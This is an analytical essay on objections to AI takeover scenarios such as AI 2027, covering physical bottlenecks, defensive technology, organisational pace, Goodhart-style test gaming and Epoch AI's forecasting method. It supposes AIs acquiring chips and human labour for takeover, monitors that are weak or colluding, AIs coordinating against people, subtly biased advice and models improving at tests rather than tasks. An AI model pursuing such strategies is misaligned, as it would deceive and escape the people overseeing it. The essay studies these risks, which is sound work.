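Money can buy skilled staff, better instruments and more tests at once, but it can't make cells divide faster. Buying existing chips is much faster than making new ones, so an AI that wanted a large share of the world's supply would have to outbid other customers, who would notice.

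Buying help also keeps the AI dependent on people. Suppliers can refuse an order, banks can freeze an account, and technicians can ask questions. Each purchase could make someone suspicious, although most people won't be looking for an AI takeover.

In AI 2027, governments and investors pay for the factories because they want what the factories make. Workers move to the special zones for high salaries and follow Agent-5's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of this requires no digital theft or secret laboratory. The physical steps are fast because people willingly do much of the work, so the missing measurements and machines matter less than people's decision to provide them.

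### Defenders speed up too

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives new technology to the attacker but not to its victims. He finds it implausible that, if medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 and kept accelerating, people would still lack wearable devices that could make and inject treatments for new infections by mid-2030. He accepts that such devices wouldn't protect against some threats, such as mosquito-sized drones.

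Defenders have an advantage in the slow steps because they can openly use laboratories, run large trials and learn from failures. But they also have to make enough devices for billions of people and persuade people to wear them, while an attacker can choose when and where to strike.

A bigger problem is that in AI 2027, the AI that designs the medicines also plans the attack, and the systems meant to monitor it are either too weak or on its side. Karnofsky gives a similar reply to the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. He argues that if AIs coordinate against people, the outcome depends on their combined strength relative to people's, not on how many companies own them.

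Faster defence helps only if defenders can trust their AI or check its advice themselves. Checking is easier when the result is clear. People can test whether a patch stops an exploit, but they would struggle to tell honest strategic advice from advice that is mostly good and subtly biased.

The order of the steps may also help defenders. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, scenario co-author Scott Alexander predicts that AI will master hacking before it can produce biological weapons. Governments would therefore face hard security questions early and might have rules in place before the more dangerous ability arrived. The scenario leaves open whether a lucky terrorist could get a small boost from a weaker model in the meantime.

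If the argument about takeover is right, an early rise in hacking ability is also a warning. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded on the day AI models solved the Zero Energy test, but with advice about patching, which is a much smaller step than making rules on AI and biology. The warning is much less useful if the AI uses its early advantage to gain more computing power or weaken the institutions that would respond.

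### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Two of them argued this earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

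In their example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They think people who expect superintelligence to cure everything ignore the trials, while people who point to the trials rarely ask how to make them faster.

Organisational delays are different from missing information. A regulator may wait for data on a drug's side effects, which only patients can provide, or for a committee that meets every three months. Only the second delay would disappear if people decided to hurry. The history of Willow Run suggests that people sometimes do hurry, and AI 2027 relies on a similar sense of emergency. Even in that scenario, new medicines move through the American regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed".

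Kapoor and colleagues write mainly about how society adopts AI, rather than about takeover. Their argument applies well to a plan in which an AI gains power by being useful, because companies and governments have to reorganise before they can hand over much of their work. It applies less well to an attacker, who doesn't ask permission and can exploit organisations' slowness, for example when they take weeks to install a patch.

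In both cases, they want a broad range of defences against AI risks, not only better-behaved models, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. Writing exploits is easy to verify, while governing a country or running an economy is open-ended.

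### Getting good without practice

AI 2027 and similar scenarios suppose that once AI can do AI research, superhuman ability in everything else soon follows. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that it will follow only where AI can practise.

Reed argues that written code is the work itself, so a model that learns to predict code learns to program. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that a model that learns more from each example wouldn't solve the problem if nobody has recorded the relevant examples.

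Simulation wouldn't solve the problem either. An AI alone in a data centre would have to judge its progress with its own tests, and might get better at the tests without getting better at the job. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed mentions a programming test where human maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions an automatic grader accepted.

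Reed's other objection to simulation is that some facts don't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how millions of customers will respond to a product they have never seen, because the customers themselves don't know. This is information-limited hardness in a strong form, and it would affect persuasion, business and war as well as laboratory science. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks, but his strategy usually collapses within minutes of meeting other players.

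If Reed is right, the early speed-up would be even more concentrated in software than the takeover argument implies. The digital steps that involve people, such as making money and winning allies, would lag behind hacking and programming.

But AIs get plenty of practice in most of these scenarios. Agent-5 works for the government and then the public for two years before the attack, and Karnofsky's AIs spread throughout the economy. Reed's objection is stronger against the jump to superintelligence inside OpenBrain's data centres during 2027, and strongest against the nanotechnology example, where an AI has to succeed at something nobody has ever practised.

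People also learn on the job, and an AI that learned much faster might need only brief experience. Reed replies that engineers couldn't develop this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. I find this less convincing, because millions of customers already bring AI companies such problems. Reed admits that some of his case is guesswork. After he wrote it in May 2026, newer models solved Zero Energy, a network they had never seen, but he would probably have expected AI to improve at hacking because it is close to programming.

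### One technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly after automating AI research, but is less sure of Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a huge number of brilliant workers could then build molecular machines within a year or two.

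It proposes that researchers choose one precisely defined technology, state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies run and which machines they can use, and estimate how long the work would take. They could make the estimate twice, once for AIs that think at human speed and once for AIs that think a hundred times faster. If the two estimates were nearly the same, something other than thinking speed would be limiting how fast the work could go.

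Epoch AI defends this kind of forecasting with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation says that a rocket's final speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so a rocket needs about 13 kilograms at launch for every kilogram that escapes, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly one kilometre a second, which raises the launch mass to about 73,000 kilograms for every kilogram that escapes.

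Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and choose liquid fuel without building anything. But no rocket reached space until 1944, after engineers had tested many engines, pumps and steering systems. His calculation showed that the goal was possible but did not show how many tests it would take. Epoch AI also concedes that it chose successful forecasts and that failed forecasts might look much worse.

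Epoch AI suggests judging what a superintelligence could do by first imagining a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. This is a response to people who object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If the expert-level AIs could build a technology within a few years, more intelligent ones presumably could too. Otherwise, researchers would at least know which extra ability the superintelligence would need.

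The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's study of energy. Binder designs a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and finds that it could double within weeks. If that is right, energy wouldn't limit a robot economy for long. A similar estimate for chip plants would be especially useful, because robots and AI systems both need chips, and AI 2027 and Karnofsky's scenario both depend on having enough of them.
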